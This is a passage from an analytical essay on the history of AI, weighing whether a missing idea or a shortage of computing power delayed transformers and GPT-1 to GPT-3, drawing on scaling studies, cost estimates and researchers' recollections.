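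When the transformer's compute increases tenfold, the LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or 24, to match its performance. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase. If the exponents were equal, the LSTM would need 7.9 times the transformer's compute at every scale, and a rich laboratory could pay for the difference.

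Extended to the size of typical training runs in 2017, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute as a transformer to match it. Those runs used around 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, judging by the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, and GPT-1 took nearly 30 times that. At GPT-1's training compute, the extended curves give a perplexity of about 22 for a transformer and about 42 for an LSTM. The LSTM would need several hundred times as much compute to catch up, or more than 10²² FLOP, while Google's largest run in 2016 took about 2 × 10²¹.

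The transformers in this comparison include improvements made after 2017, but these explain little of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the main improvements, the older-style transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, and its exponent was 0.089.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Extending these curves to GPT-1 is risky. By the usual rule, the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, one four-hundredth of GPT-1's total, and small errors in the exponents grow over a gap that large. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of all algorithmic progress up to 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with 3,360-fold originally.

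The LSTMs may also have been weaker than the best of their time. Each had a single layer with at most 384 units, and training carried gradients back over only 32 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did worse at every size they tested. But Google's best LSTM of 2016 had two layers of 8,192 units, each followed by a step that compressed its output to 1,024 numbers. This design gives the network a large memory while keeping the matrices manageable.

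The 2018 comparison suggests that this matters. The two-layer LSTM took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the transformer took about 3 × 10¹⁸ if it also had ten passes over the news text. At those budgets, Gundlach's curves predict perplexities of roughly 60 for the LSTM and 35 for the transformer, but Peters and colleagues measured 39.7 and 40.7. The absolute numbers aren't comparable because the texts and tokens differ, but a gap as large as the predicted one should still have been visible. Short sentences probably explain part of the discrepancy, and a better LSTM design may explain some of the rest.

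Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap or even change the scaling exponent. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. The other estimates they cite for the move from LSTMs to transformers are somewhat lower than their own, at about 60-fold in one case and 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP in another. An earlier study of speech found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but other earlier research found that a network's design hardly affects its exponent.

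The direction of the result is still believable because it agrees with Kaplan's. Larger models get better at using distant text, and an LSTM has trouble keeping that text available. At GPT-1's scale, a well-designed LSTM might have needed ten to a few hundred times as much compute to match the transformer on long passages. At GPT-3's scale, even ten times the compute would have been unaffordable in 2020.

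### Adding one attention head

Without the transformer, researchers could still have combined LSTMs with attention, as they had been doing with recurrent networks since 2014. In 2019, Merity tested how well this combination could perform, working alone on one graphics card.

Merity's model has four LSTM layers of 1,024 units. After one of them, a single attention head looks up the outputs for earlier characters. The model stores each of these outputs only once, and the attention head needs just one matrix multiplication, for the query, so it adds little computation. Each layer also has a feed-forward part much like a transformer's. Merity trained the model on 90 million characters of Wikipedia and measured how many bits per character it needed to predict a held-out part. The table includes other people's results on the same test, as Merity lists them.

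| Model | Parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM without attention | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Well-tuned LSTM | 48 million | 1.195 |
| LSTM with extra gating | 48 million | 1.146 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 44 million | 1.11 |
| Merity's LSTM, one attention head | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM, four attention heads | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 41 million | 1.06 |
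| Sparse Transformer, 30 layers | 95 million | 0.99 |

The drop from 1.330 to 1.076 exaggerates the value of attention, because Merity did not tune the version without it. The improvement over the two better LSTMs is 0.07 to 0.12 bits. That was still enough for Merity's model to beat an early transformer of similar size and come close to Transformer-XL, a stronger 2019 design that carries memory from one stretch of text to the next. One attention head did nearly as well as four, and training took about half a day.

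So a hybrid of this kind could have competed with the first transformers at small scale, but its performance at large scale is less clear. The Wikipedia test has less than a tenth of the text GPT-1 used, and Merity trained only one size of model, which gives no scaling exponent. The attention head should help with distant text, where Kaplan's LSTMs fell behind. But the LSTM layers still have to process text in order, so a large hybrid would have taken far longer to train on long passages than a transformer.

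Merity also took the hybrid's feed-forward part and scaled dot product from the transformer. He knew from two years of other people's results that attention within a text was useful, which a team in 2016 would have had to discover for itself.

### A recurrent network that beats transformers

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that a recurrent network called xLSTM had a lower loss than transformers at equal training compute, across the whole range tested. This seems at first to overturn the case against LSTMs. The comparison covered 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest run took 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, about a thousand times GPT-1's total, and all the runs together took about as much compute as GPT-3.

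This xLSTM has more in common with the fast weight networks of 1991 than with the LSTM of 1997. Like the 1991 networks, it builds its memory from products of values and keys. Its gates depend on the current input and not, as in the older LSTM, on the network's previous output, so training can process all positions in parallel. It also alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does.

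xLSTM's advantage comes largely from long texts. Most of the runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the compute a transformer needs to compare every query with every key grows with the square of the length. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM and the transformer reach about the same loss when they have the same number of parameters and each gets the best amount of training for its size. Because xLSTM needs less compute to link distant words, the same amount of compute can train a larger model, which predicts better.

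A laboratory in 2012 to 2016 would have gained much less from this. At GPT-1's length of 512 tokens, these comparisons add only about 11% to the arithmetic, but at 8,192 tokens they would add as much as 180% in a network of the same width.

The researchers also have an interest in the outcome. They work at a university in Linz, Austria, and at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, invented the LSTM with Schmidhuber. They trained both kinds of network with a procedure they had first developed for xLSTM, and their transformer follows Llama 2, a design from 2023. A transformer with its own training procedure and newer parts might have closed some of the gap. But they published their code and data, and a result that holds over so many runs is unlikely to come from one unlucky setting.

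The study is weak evidence that the LSTM of 2016 would have scaled, because the network it scaled up was different. It is better evidence that the transformer was not the only design that could have led to large language models. A network with no softmax attention and a fixed-size memory can match a good transformer at 7 billion parameters, provided that it can train in parallel.

### Would progress have stalled?

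In 2021, Gwern and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued about this in an online discussion of how suddenly AI might improve. Gwern saw the transformer as a clean break because recurrent networks could not make good use of more computing power and no small change would have fixed that. Without the transformer, Gwern imagined, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a large recurrent model, seen little benefit, and stopped. Researchers would have kept using recurrent models with under 100 million parameters, and other companies would not have built the large models that followed GPT-3. As evidence, Gwern pointed out that no better recurrent network had appeared in the meantime.

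Christiano called this "a bad guess at the counterfactual". What would have happened depends on what other researchers would have tried, and we can't learn that from a world in which most of them had switched to transformers. He also asked what exactly Gwern was removing from history, since attention combined with LSTMs was already popular when the transformer appeared. He wanted to know whether Gwern's scenario assumed that nobody had invented attention in 2014, or that researchers had invented it but never thought of using it to relate the parts of a text to each other.

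Gwern was mostly right about plain LSTMs. Gundlach's exponents support the claim that they use extra computing less well than transformers do, and a large investment in them would probably have disappointed OpenAI. But the claim that they would have stayed below 100 million parameters was too strong even in 2021. Google's 2016 LSTM had 151 million parameters in its recurrent layers alone, and its perplexity was still falling when the graphics cards ran out of memory. Shazeer and colleagues had reached 137 billion parameters by adding mixture-of-experts layers, and were aiming for a trillion.

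Christiano has the stronger argument about the field as a whole. Merity's hybrid was competitive with early transformers in 2019, and parallel recurrent networks have since matched good transformers at 7 billion parameters, so researchers did eventually build the better recurrent network that Gwern found missing. But they did so eight years after the transformer, when they could copy its layout and had a large industry to pay for the experiments. Without those advantages, the search could have taken longer.

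The length of the delay depends on what is missing, which is Christiano's question. If only the 2017 paper had never appeared, the delay would probably have been a year or two, since other groups were close to the same design. If nobody had thought of using attention without recurrence, laboratories would probably have kept building LSTMs with attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Those could have supported tools like ELMo and perhaps a decent substitute for GPT-1, but a substitute for GPT-3 would have required a recurrent network that trains in parallel.

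## Was the missing ingredient an idea?

The processors, the text and the parts of the network needed for GPT-1 all seem to have been available before 2018, so researchers probably lacked either the design or a reason to build it. The case for a missing idea is weaker for the larger models, because only a company like Google could have trained GPT-2 in 2014 or 2015, and nobody could have trained GPT-3 until at least 2017.

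The transformer's design and the reason to build it are separate ideas. The architectural idea is to drop recurrence and use only attention to connect the words of a text. The strategic idea is that a network trained to predict the next token of general text will learn to do many tasks it wasn't trained for if it is made much larger. Vaswani's team had the architectural idea in 2017 and used it mainly for translation. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had part of the strategic idea two months earlier, when they trained an LSTM on product reviews. In *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, Pearce thinks of that LSTM as "GPT-0".

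### Which idea was scarcer?

"Attention Is All You Need" explained how to build a transformer in June 2017, so what laboratories did next is a rough test of what else was missing. ULMFiT and ELMo appeared early in 2018, GPT-1 in June, and Google's BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, in October. ULMFiT's Jeremy Howard, commenting online as jph00, recalls that specialists did not consider language models particularly promising, and that Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT-1, cited both ULMFiT and ELMo as inspirations for it. By the end of 2018, several groups had found that pretraining on general text helps with other tasks.

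Far fewer people believed that size alone would bring broad ability. Gwern (2022) writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that most researchers first saw GPT-3 as a waste of computing that had produced moderate benchmark gains, and that half a year later many of them called the result obvious. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also notes that by late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, no other laboratory had released an ordinary language model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. Five months is a short time to raise money and train such a model, so the delay doesn't prove that other laboratories were unconvinced.

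In 2017, three years before GPT-3, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to master the game of Go. By OpenAI's estimate, this took about half as much computing as GPT-3. The work was easier to organize, because much of the computing went into practice games that many processors could play independently, but it shows that a company was already willing to use computing on that scale for a board game.

By this test, the strategic idea of making language models bigger was much rarer than the architectural idea behind the transformer. Four groups were within a step or two of the transformer by mid-2017, and anyone could copy it afterwards. Three years later, only a few people were willing to risk millions of dollars on a bigger language model.

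### What people expected of a language model

Most parts of the strategic idea were familiar by 2013. Hinton (2013), in *Lecture 10 Recurrent neural networks*, taught students that a program can get a teaching signal from an unlabeled sequence by trying to predict the next term. But researchers mostly wanted language models as components of other programs. Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, a talk given at Google, described language modeling as an artificial intelligence problem, but two of the talk's three main sets of results were about speech recognition, where a language model helps to choose between sentences that sound alike. The third was about a small standard collection of text.

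At least one group had already trained a large text generator. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2011) trained a recurrent network to predict text one character at a time, using eight high-end graphics cards for five days. As far as they knew, it was the largest application of a recurrent network to date. If the cards were half as fast as a GTX 580 and ran at 30% utilisation, training took about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-1's total but more than AlexNet took a year later.

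The results looked unpromising. *CSC321 Lecture 9 Recurrent neural nets* (Grosse and Srivastava, 2015) reproduces a paragraph generated by one of the group's networks. It begins with a man who became President in the Revolutionary War and "forgave Opus Paul at Rome". The spelling is correct and the grammar nearly so, but the paragraph soon drifts to "lower coil trains". In 2015, Karpathy published an essay on recurrent networks that could imitate Shakespeare and computer code. In a forum thread about it, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, one reader judged the imitation code little better than the output of a table of short word sequences.

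The best-known evidence for the idea-limited explanation is Karpathy's recollection, which Willison quotes, that progress around 2011 felt limited mainly by algorithms. Of a computer ten times as big, Karpathy writes, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for." When the GPT-3 paper came out, he realized that this had changed, because a bigger model of the same kind was now better at a wide range of practical tasks.

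Other researchers at the time did want bigger computers. In *Focus on the future, learn from the past*, Andrew Ng recalls a diagram that Adam Coates and Honglak Lee had drawn from small experiments. It showed that a range of models performed better at larger sizes. Ng, then at Stanford, presented it in 2010 and gives it as the main reason he started Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Coates later built the 2013 Stanford cluster, which could have trained GPT-1 in about a month.

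Ng and Coates therefore believed in scale, had evidence for it, and had nearly the right machine. They also liked training on unlabelled data, but they used images. So Karpathy's remark can't be true of the whole field. In 2013 nobody had the combination of general text, next-token prediction and a very large network, or a reason to prefer it to other large projects.

### What the participants remember

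Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, worked on both the 2011 text generator and AlexNet. In a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), he says that by about 2010 he was sure a large, deep network would succeed if it had enough labelled examples and computing power. This belief in scale led him to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, but gave him no reason to enlarge the text generator, which learned from unlabelled text and had no obvious task.

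Sutskever says OpenAI believed in scale from the very beginning but had to work out what to use it for. One early answer was prediction, because a program must pick up the regularities behind text to predict it well. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's first really big project used reinforcement learning to play the video game Dota 2. In Sutskever's view, the hard part of learning from unlabelled text was seeing that predicting the next token "is a worthwhile goal at all". The LSTM trained on product reviews gave the first good evidence that it was, and the transformer came out two months later.

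Alec Radford, the lead author of the GPT-1 paper, did not foresee what the model would do. Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023) reprints his account of a late night at the office when he kept predicting that the model would fail at some task, quickly wrote a test, and found that "it could kind of do x". The project wasn't part of a grand plan either. In the Boston Globe's *How a couple of Olin College students* (2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that the company liked Radford and supported him in doing "whatever he wanted". The GPT-1 paper presents its tests of the model without fine-tuning as a way to understand why pretraining helps. From this, Pearce, in *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, infers that the team discovered gradually, and somewhat by accident, how useful the model was when it just continued a text.

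All these people were speaking after the success, when it is tempting to remember having had more foresight than they did. Radford's story is credible partly because he claims little foresight.

The architectural idea also met with doubt, and it took longer to become useful than its simplicity suggests. Jakob Uszkoreit began thinking about self-attention around 2014, according to WIRED's *The Fateful Eight* (2024). After the sentence-pair network of 2016, he wanted to try longer texts, but his collaborators preferred to put what they had into Google's products. The first translation prototypes only matched the LSTMs. Then Noam Shazeer joined and wrote his own version of the code, which worked much better. Uszkoreit says such mechanisms need very careful implementation "to even show any signs of life".

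If someone had told a laboratory in 2013 to drop recurrence and use attention alone, without further details, the laboratory might well have built a network no better than an LSTM and given up. The useful recipe also includes scaled attention scores, multiple heads, the placement of the residual connections and a step-size schedule.

### What one sentence would be worth

dynomight's survivors, who rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember that 10²¹ FLOP and a great deal of text will produce a useful language model, have the strategic idea without the architectural one. dynomight compares them to Romans who find a chest of gold in Carthage with a label saying that it came from an island in the Atlantic. The Romans were poor shipbuilders and had no reason to explore an empty ocean, but the label would have given them a reason to learn.

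The Moon landing was a project of this kind. In 1961 Americans knew the relevant physics and knew they wanted the result, so the government could plan a long, expensive effort. Dynomight argues that in 2000 nobody knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost, how long the work would take, or how good the result would be. Researchers therefore advanced in "little hops", each of which had to look worthwhile by itself. The survivors' sentence gives them the cost and a rough idea of the result, but no method.

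Knowing that 10²¹ FLOP is enough would help the survivors find the method indirectly. Suppose they train an LSTM with that much compute. Judging by the later comparisons with transformers, the model would probably disappoint them. A real laboratory with that result in 2014 might reasonably have concluded that large language models were a dead end. The survivors would instead conclude that they had the wrong network and look for a better one.

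If researchers had received the sentence in January 2012, GPT-2 might have appeared two to three years earlier. This estimate assumes that attention still arrives in September 2014, because the sentence doesn't hint at it. The transformer actually took another 33 months, and GPT-2 another 20 after that. Researchers who knew that a much better network was possible might have halved the first interval and needed perhaps six months for the second, which would have put GPT-2 in the middle of 2016. If their search had also led them to attention sooner, the gain might have been four years.

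Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made a similar guess about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some 50% of his way" to it. Half of the seven years from 2012 to GPT-2 is three and a half years, which is close to the earlier guess, though Wiener's 50% is a figure of speech and not a measurement.

Recent history suggests that a convincing demonstration can save a lot of time. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the company worked for years on models that reason through a problem before answering. After OpenAI showed one in September 2024, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic followed within a few months. The survivors in dynomight's story couldn't expect to move as fast, because those companies already had strong models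 and large clusters, and some may have been working on the same thing. The survivors trust the sentence, but the slow response to GPT-3 shows that even a published recipe with results may not persuade people at first.

They would also need access to the machine. Gwern recalls that in 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec warned that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers were allowed to use them, because physics simulations would get priority.

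### Could anyone have justified the belief?

It is misleading to call the strategic idea easy if training the model was the only way to justify it. In 2012 the evidence was poor, and the usual measure of progress, bits per character, made it look worse. In Gwern's example, "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that doesn't connect "Janelle" with "she" has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only 0.014 bits per character. ByteNet's improvement over Graves's LSTM was 0.36 bits per character, about 26 times as much. A researcher who saw the average error fall by another hundredth of a bit could not tell that the model had learned something as important as who a pronoun refers to.

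There were also good reasons to expect failure. Gwern lists several: models might need more text than exists, might have to be absurdly large, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Even after GPT-2, Gwern expected the gains from scaling to fade at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 passed that size, and the gains showed no sign of fading.

Sceptics before 2017 were also partly right about the networks they had. Making an LSTM bigger probably would not have made it generally capable at any price a company would have paid, so scaling up became a good bet only once the transformer was available. The scaling measurements for LSTMs cast doubt on Gwern's 2020 claim that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, given enough computing and text.

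Hindsight also makes the question harder to judge, because it draws attention to the one bet that succeeded. Gwern names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, as early believers in the importance of scale. But believers in scale backed many projects. Google's 2016 architecture search used 25 times as much computing as GPT-1 to look for better network designs automatically. It seemed a sensible way to make progress with more computing. Gwern, who had been very interested in such searches, now considers them a waste compared with enlarging a standard model. The Dota 2 system, the Stanford image network and Google's cat detector were also large bets on simple methods. An investor in 2013 who firmly believed in scale would still have had to choose among such projects.

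This objection has much less force for GPT-1 than for GPT-3. At the GTX 580's launch price of $500, as given by Gwern, the 67 cards for GPT-1 would have cost about $33,500, so the field could have afforded to try a dozen ideas of that size and see most of them fail. Nobody had to believe in GPT-3 at that point, because each result made the next step easier to defend. Training compute rose about fivefold from the LSTM trained on reviews to GPT-1, then about twelvefold to GPT-2 and 300-fold to GPT-3. Before the step to GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues had measured how steadily the error falls as models grow. Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that companies love such a recipe for scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest.

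So in the early 2010s researchers lacked only the modest belief that a large language model was worth a month of training on a small cluster. Google acted on a similar belief in 2016, when it trained an LSTM. Before then, researchers could have justified such an attempt as a gamble, though they might not have found the right network without many more experiments.

### Dates with the recipe in hand

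Suppose a good laboratory receives the whole recipe in January 2012, including the network details and training settings, and trusts it. The table gives the earliest plausible date for each model.

| Model | Actual date | With the recipe | Time gained | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | late 2012 or 2013 | about 5 years | writing the software |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2014 or 2015 | about 4 years | memory, and splitting the model across cards |
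| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2018, perhaps 2017 | 2 to 3 years | number and speed of cards |

To train GPT-1, the laboratory could order cards and a fast network immediately. Its programmers might need six months to write their own code for the smaller operations, for computing the gradient and for exchanging it between cards. They would make mistakes, so the schedule should allow for two or three failed attempts at a run that lasts five or six weeks. The model would be finished by the end of 2012 if all went well, and in 2013 otherwise.

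GPT-2 would have needed the larger memory of the K40, which arrived late in 2013. By then the laboratory would have had a working GPT-1 to show to whoever was paying for the cards. A company that moved quickly could have finished GPT-2 in the second half of 2014, but 2015 is more likely.

The date for GPT-3 is the least certain. The V100, released in 2017, can do up to 125 × 10¹² operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, about 1,100 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in three months, compared with 14,000 P100s. At 20%, it would have taken 1,600 V100s. One company already had computing power on nearly that scale in 2017, which it used for AlphaGo Zero. The laboratory would also have had two or three years of practice in splitting GPT-2 across chips, and a reason to keep improving its software. Training GPT-3 in 2018 therefore seems plausible. To finish in 2017, a company would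 have had to buy thousands of P100s with only GPT-2 as evidence that a larger model was worth building.

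## Was it a shortage of computing power for experiments?

A laboratory that knew the recipe could have trained GPT-1 in 2012. Without the recipe, researchers would also have needed to run experiments to learn which network to build and whether a large run was worthwhile. The case that computing power was the limit is strongest here, because laboratories in those years perhaps had enough for the final run but not for the experiments leading up to it.

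### The run and the search

Suppose a team makes a hundred trial runs, each using a tenth of the final model's training compute. Together, the trials use ten times as much compute as the final run. For GPT-1, the trials would take 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 67 gaming cards that could have trained the model in a month would have needed ten months for the trials. For GPT-2, the trials would take 10²² FLOP, more than OpenAI's estimate for any of Google's 2016 projects.

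AI companies still spend far more on other research computing than on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Even OpenAI therefore spent only between nine and ten dollars on other work for each dollar on final runs. Some of that money went to generating training text rather than searching for better methods. Cards also sit idle more often during experiments, so the gap in calculations performed is smaller than the gap in spending. A tenfold allowance for trials is therefore fairly generous.

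Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show how many experiments a company can avoid by using a known method.

A hundred trials would be enough only for a team that already had roughly the right network. dynomight describes the search without that head start as a feedback loop across the whole field. Cheaper computing let people test larger models, promising results attracted more researchers, and their ideas led to better results, which brought in money for more computing. If language models came about this way, the search took thousands of experiments by many groups, and most of those experiments produced no progress.

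### What Titan would have charged

In May 2026, MIT FutureTech published the broadest version of this argument. Its history begins in 1948, when Claude Shannon showed how to predict English text from the preceding words and proposed the measure of uncertainty on which the loss used to train today's language models is based. Frank Rosenblatt introduced an artificial neuron in 1957 and was discussing networks with several layers by 1962. In 1990, two veterans of the field, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, blamed slow computers for keeping neural networks small. MIT FutureTech concludes that with more computing power the remaining ideas might have come sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising. The supply of training text also depended on computing, because people needed cheap computers before they could fill the web with text.

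To show how much hardware mattered, MIT FutureTech estimates the price of 10²⁶ FLOP, about what it takes to train a current frontier model. All prices are in today's dollars.

| Machine | Year | Price of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1946 | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan | 2012 | $12 billion |
| Rented H100s | 2026 | $105 million |

The Titan figure is based on the machine's $97 million cost spread over seven years, plus electricity, and assumes 25% utilisation. At that rate, one Titan would need 470 years, so the $12 billion pays for many Titans. The 2026 figure assumes that an NVIDIA H100 card rents for $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation.

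The price of computation fell by a factor of about 700 billion between 1946 and 2012, which is strong evidence that hardware held back AI in those decades. From 2012 to 2026 it fell only 114-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year. MIT FutureTech estimates that investment has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2012, or 700 million-fold in total. That figure seems to measure training compute rather than dollars, because AlexNet's two cards cost about $1,000, and 700 million times that would be $700 billion for a single run. If it does measure compute, dividing it by the 114-fold fall in price gives a six-million-fold rise in spending.

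Even after this correction, spending grew tens of thousands of times as much as efficiency. Training runs therefore grew after 2012 mainly because companies chose to buy more hardware, which suggests that willingness to pay mattered more than the price. Companies may have become willing only after affordable cards had produced good results, which is dynomight's loop again. That would support the compute-limited explanation, but more for the large models than for GPT-1. The next table uses MIT FutureTech's price for Titan and allows the search ten times as much computing as the final run.

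| Model | Final run at the 2012 price | Search at ten times that |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| GPT-2 | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| GPT-3 | $38 million | $380 million |

A search for GPT-1 would have cost about a tenth of what Google reportedly paid for the equipment behind its cat detector. Salaries would have cost more than the computing. A search for GPT-3 would have cost more than the BlueGene/L supercomputer, so a shortage of computing power does explain why that model wasn't built earlier.

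### What Google's searches found

By 2015 Google had enough graphics cards for a large search for better neural networks. Jeff Dean, who helped lead the company's work on neural networks, said in a talk that year that it regularly used dozens of machines for one model, each with up to eight cards, according to McCormick's notes, *Jeff Dean Keynote at GTC 2015* (2016). Google then ran two very large searches, and neither found the transformer.

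In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) had one neural network propose designs for others. Their program trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy, and adjusted the proposing network to favor designs like the successful ones. For images, the proposing network chose such things as the height, width and number of filters in each layer, and used a form of attention to decide which layers to connect. For text, it assembled a recurrent cell from simple operations like addition, multiplication and tanh. The best cell had a perplexity of 62.4 on a small standard corpus, 3.6 better than the previous record. But every cell it could propose combined the current word with the network's previous output, so no amount of computing would have led it to a network without recurrence.

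In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), Britz, Goldie and colleagues used over 250,000 GPU-hours to test variations of an LSTM-style translation model with attention. At 30% utilisation, that is about 10²¹ FLOP, ten times what it took to train GPT-1. They wrote that exhaustive searches of this kind were "prohibitively expensive" for translation, and that the expense had kept researchers to well-established designs. This is good evidence from the time that a shortage of computing power limited experiments.

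The experiments also show why searching for a good design takes a lot of computing power. The team trained each variant four times, because results differ with the random starting values. With eight encoder layers and residual connections, only one of the four runs trained properly, but its result was among the better ones. A team with enough computing power for only one run would probably have given up on the design.

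In one experiment, Britz and colleagues came close to asking whether a translation program needs an elaborate recurrent memory. They suspected that attention might make the gates unnecessary in the decoder, the half that writes the translation. When they replaced the decoder's gated cells with plain recurrent ones, the BLEU score fell from 21.8 to 15.4. They concluded that the decoder carries information in its own memory and doesn't rely on attention alone. This was true of their network, where attention covered only the source sentence. The transformer, which their colleagues at Google published three months later, also gave the decoder attention over the words it had already written.

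A shortage of computing power does not explain the difference between the two projects. The smaller "base" transformer of Vaswani and colleagues trained in twelve hours on eight P100 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours. Britz and colleagues had enough computing power for roughly a thousand such runs, even allowing for their slower GPUs.

The computing power a search needs also depends on the search method. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) describes a program that found a better recurrent cell than Zoph and Le's in about ten hours on a single gaming card, using less than a thousandth of the card-hours their search took. So even where a search needed more computing power than was available, the obstacle could have been that nobody had thought of a more efficient way to search.

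Outside Google, whether computing power was a constraint depended on how many graphics cards a group had. A GTX 580 has about a sixth of a P100's speed, so at equal utilisation, training one base transformer would take 24 days on one card. Someone with two cards, like AlexNet's creators, could have tried about thirty versions a year, which is probably too few. The Stanford cluster of 2013 could have trained each version in about half a day, including the exchange of gradients, which would have allowed several hundred trials a year. But its owners would have had to use the whole cluster for text, and nobody had given them a reason to do that.

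### Why a good method can look ordinary in a small trial

Small trials help only if they correctly show which method will be better at larger scale. Suppose a new method trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP only matches the old one trained with half as much, but gains on it by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer gained on the LSTM in the measurements of Gundlach and colleagues. At 10¹⁷ FLOP the new method is slightly ahead, and at 10²⁰ the old one needs 17 times as much compute to match it. A laboratory that can only run trials at 10¹⁶ FLOP will reject the new method. Gundlach and colleagues call this the difficulty of early identification, and point out that limited computing can therefore stop researchers from discovering a better method as well as from using it.

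Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested some later methods this way in GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the method makes training less efficient.

| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million |
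|---|---|---|
| Rotary position vectors | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token looks up only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first two methods help at both sizes. The others look harmful in the small model and roughly neutral in the larger one. This is weak evidence, because the experiments cover only two sizes and neither of the others reaches a gain above 1. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. With both kinds of modified attention, the larger model ended with a lower loss than the unmodified one, which should have given a gain of at least 1.

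Sanderson and colleagues class the transformer as "compute-dependent", meaning that most of its benefit appears at large scale. They rely partly on a speech recognition study in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale. But in translation, even the smaller transformer of 2017 beat earlier models that used much more training compute. It scored 27.3 BLEU on English to German. The best earlier single model, an LSTM with mixture-of-experts layers, scored 26.0 with six times as much compute, and the best combination of several models scored 26.4 with 23 times as much.

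Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer used computing power 20 to 50 times more efficiently, but they compare it with combined models, which use much more computing power to raise a score by about a point. Sixfold is a fairer figure for English-to-German translation, and it is a minimum because the transformer also scored higher.

The transformer's advantage also appears in far smaller experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss that takes the transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, one GTX 580 can do the arithmetic for the transformer in 35 minutes and for the LSTM in under five hours. A student in 2012 with one gaming card and a well-built transformer could have seen the difference within a day.

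The difficulty was building the transformer well, as Uszkoreit's first prototypes showed. Tests on short, separate sentences also hid most of its advantage. So it could look ordinary in a trial, mostly for reasons that more computing power could have helped with only by allowing more attempts.

Early identification would have been much harder for GPT-3, because small models showed little sign that a large one could learn a task from examples in its prompt. Gwern concedes that even someone who had derived the whole transformer on a small collection of text could not have told that such learning was possible.

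### The computing behind 36 ideas

Another way to estimate how much computing an idea needs is to add up the arithmetic operations in the experiments its paper reports. Barnett (2025) does this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly available models from 2024. The total is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the transformer, about half of what GPT-1 took, and 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for subword tokens.

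Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI research by restricting hardware. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have produced about half of the innovations in the way they did. About half would also have been possible if total computation had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2.

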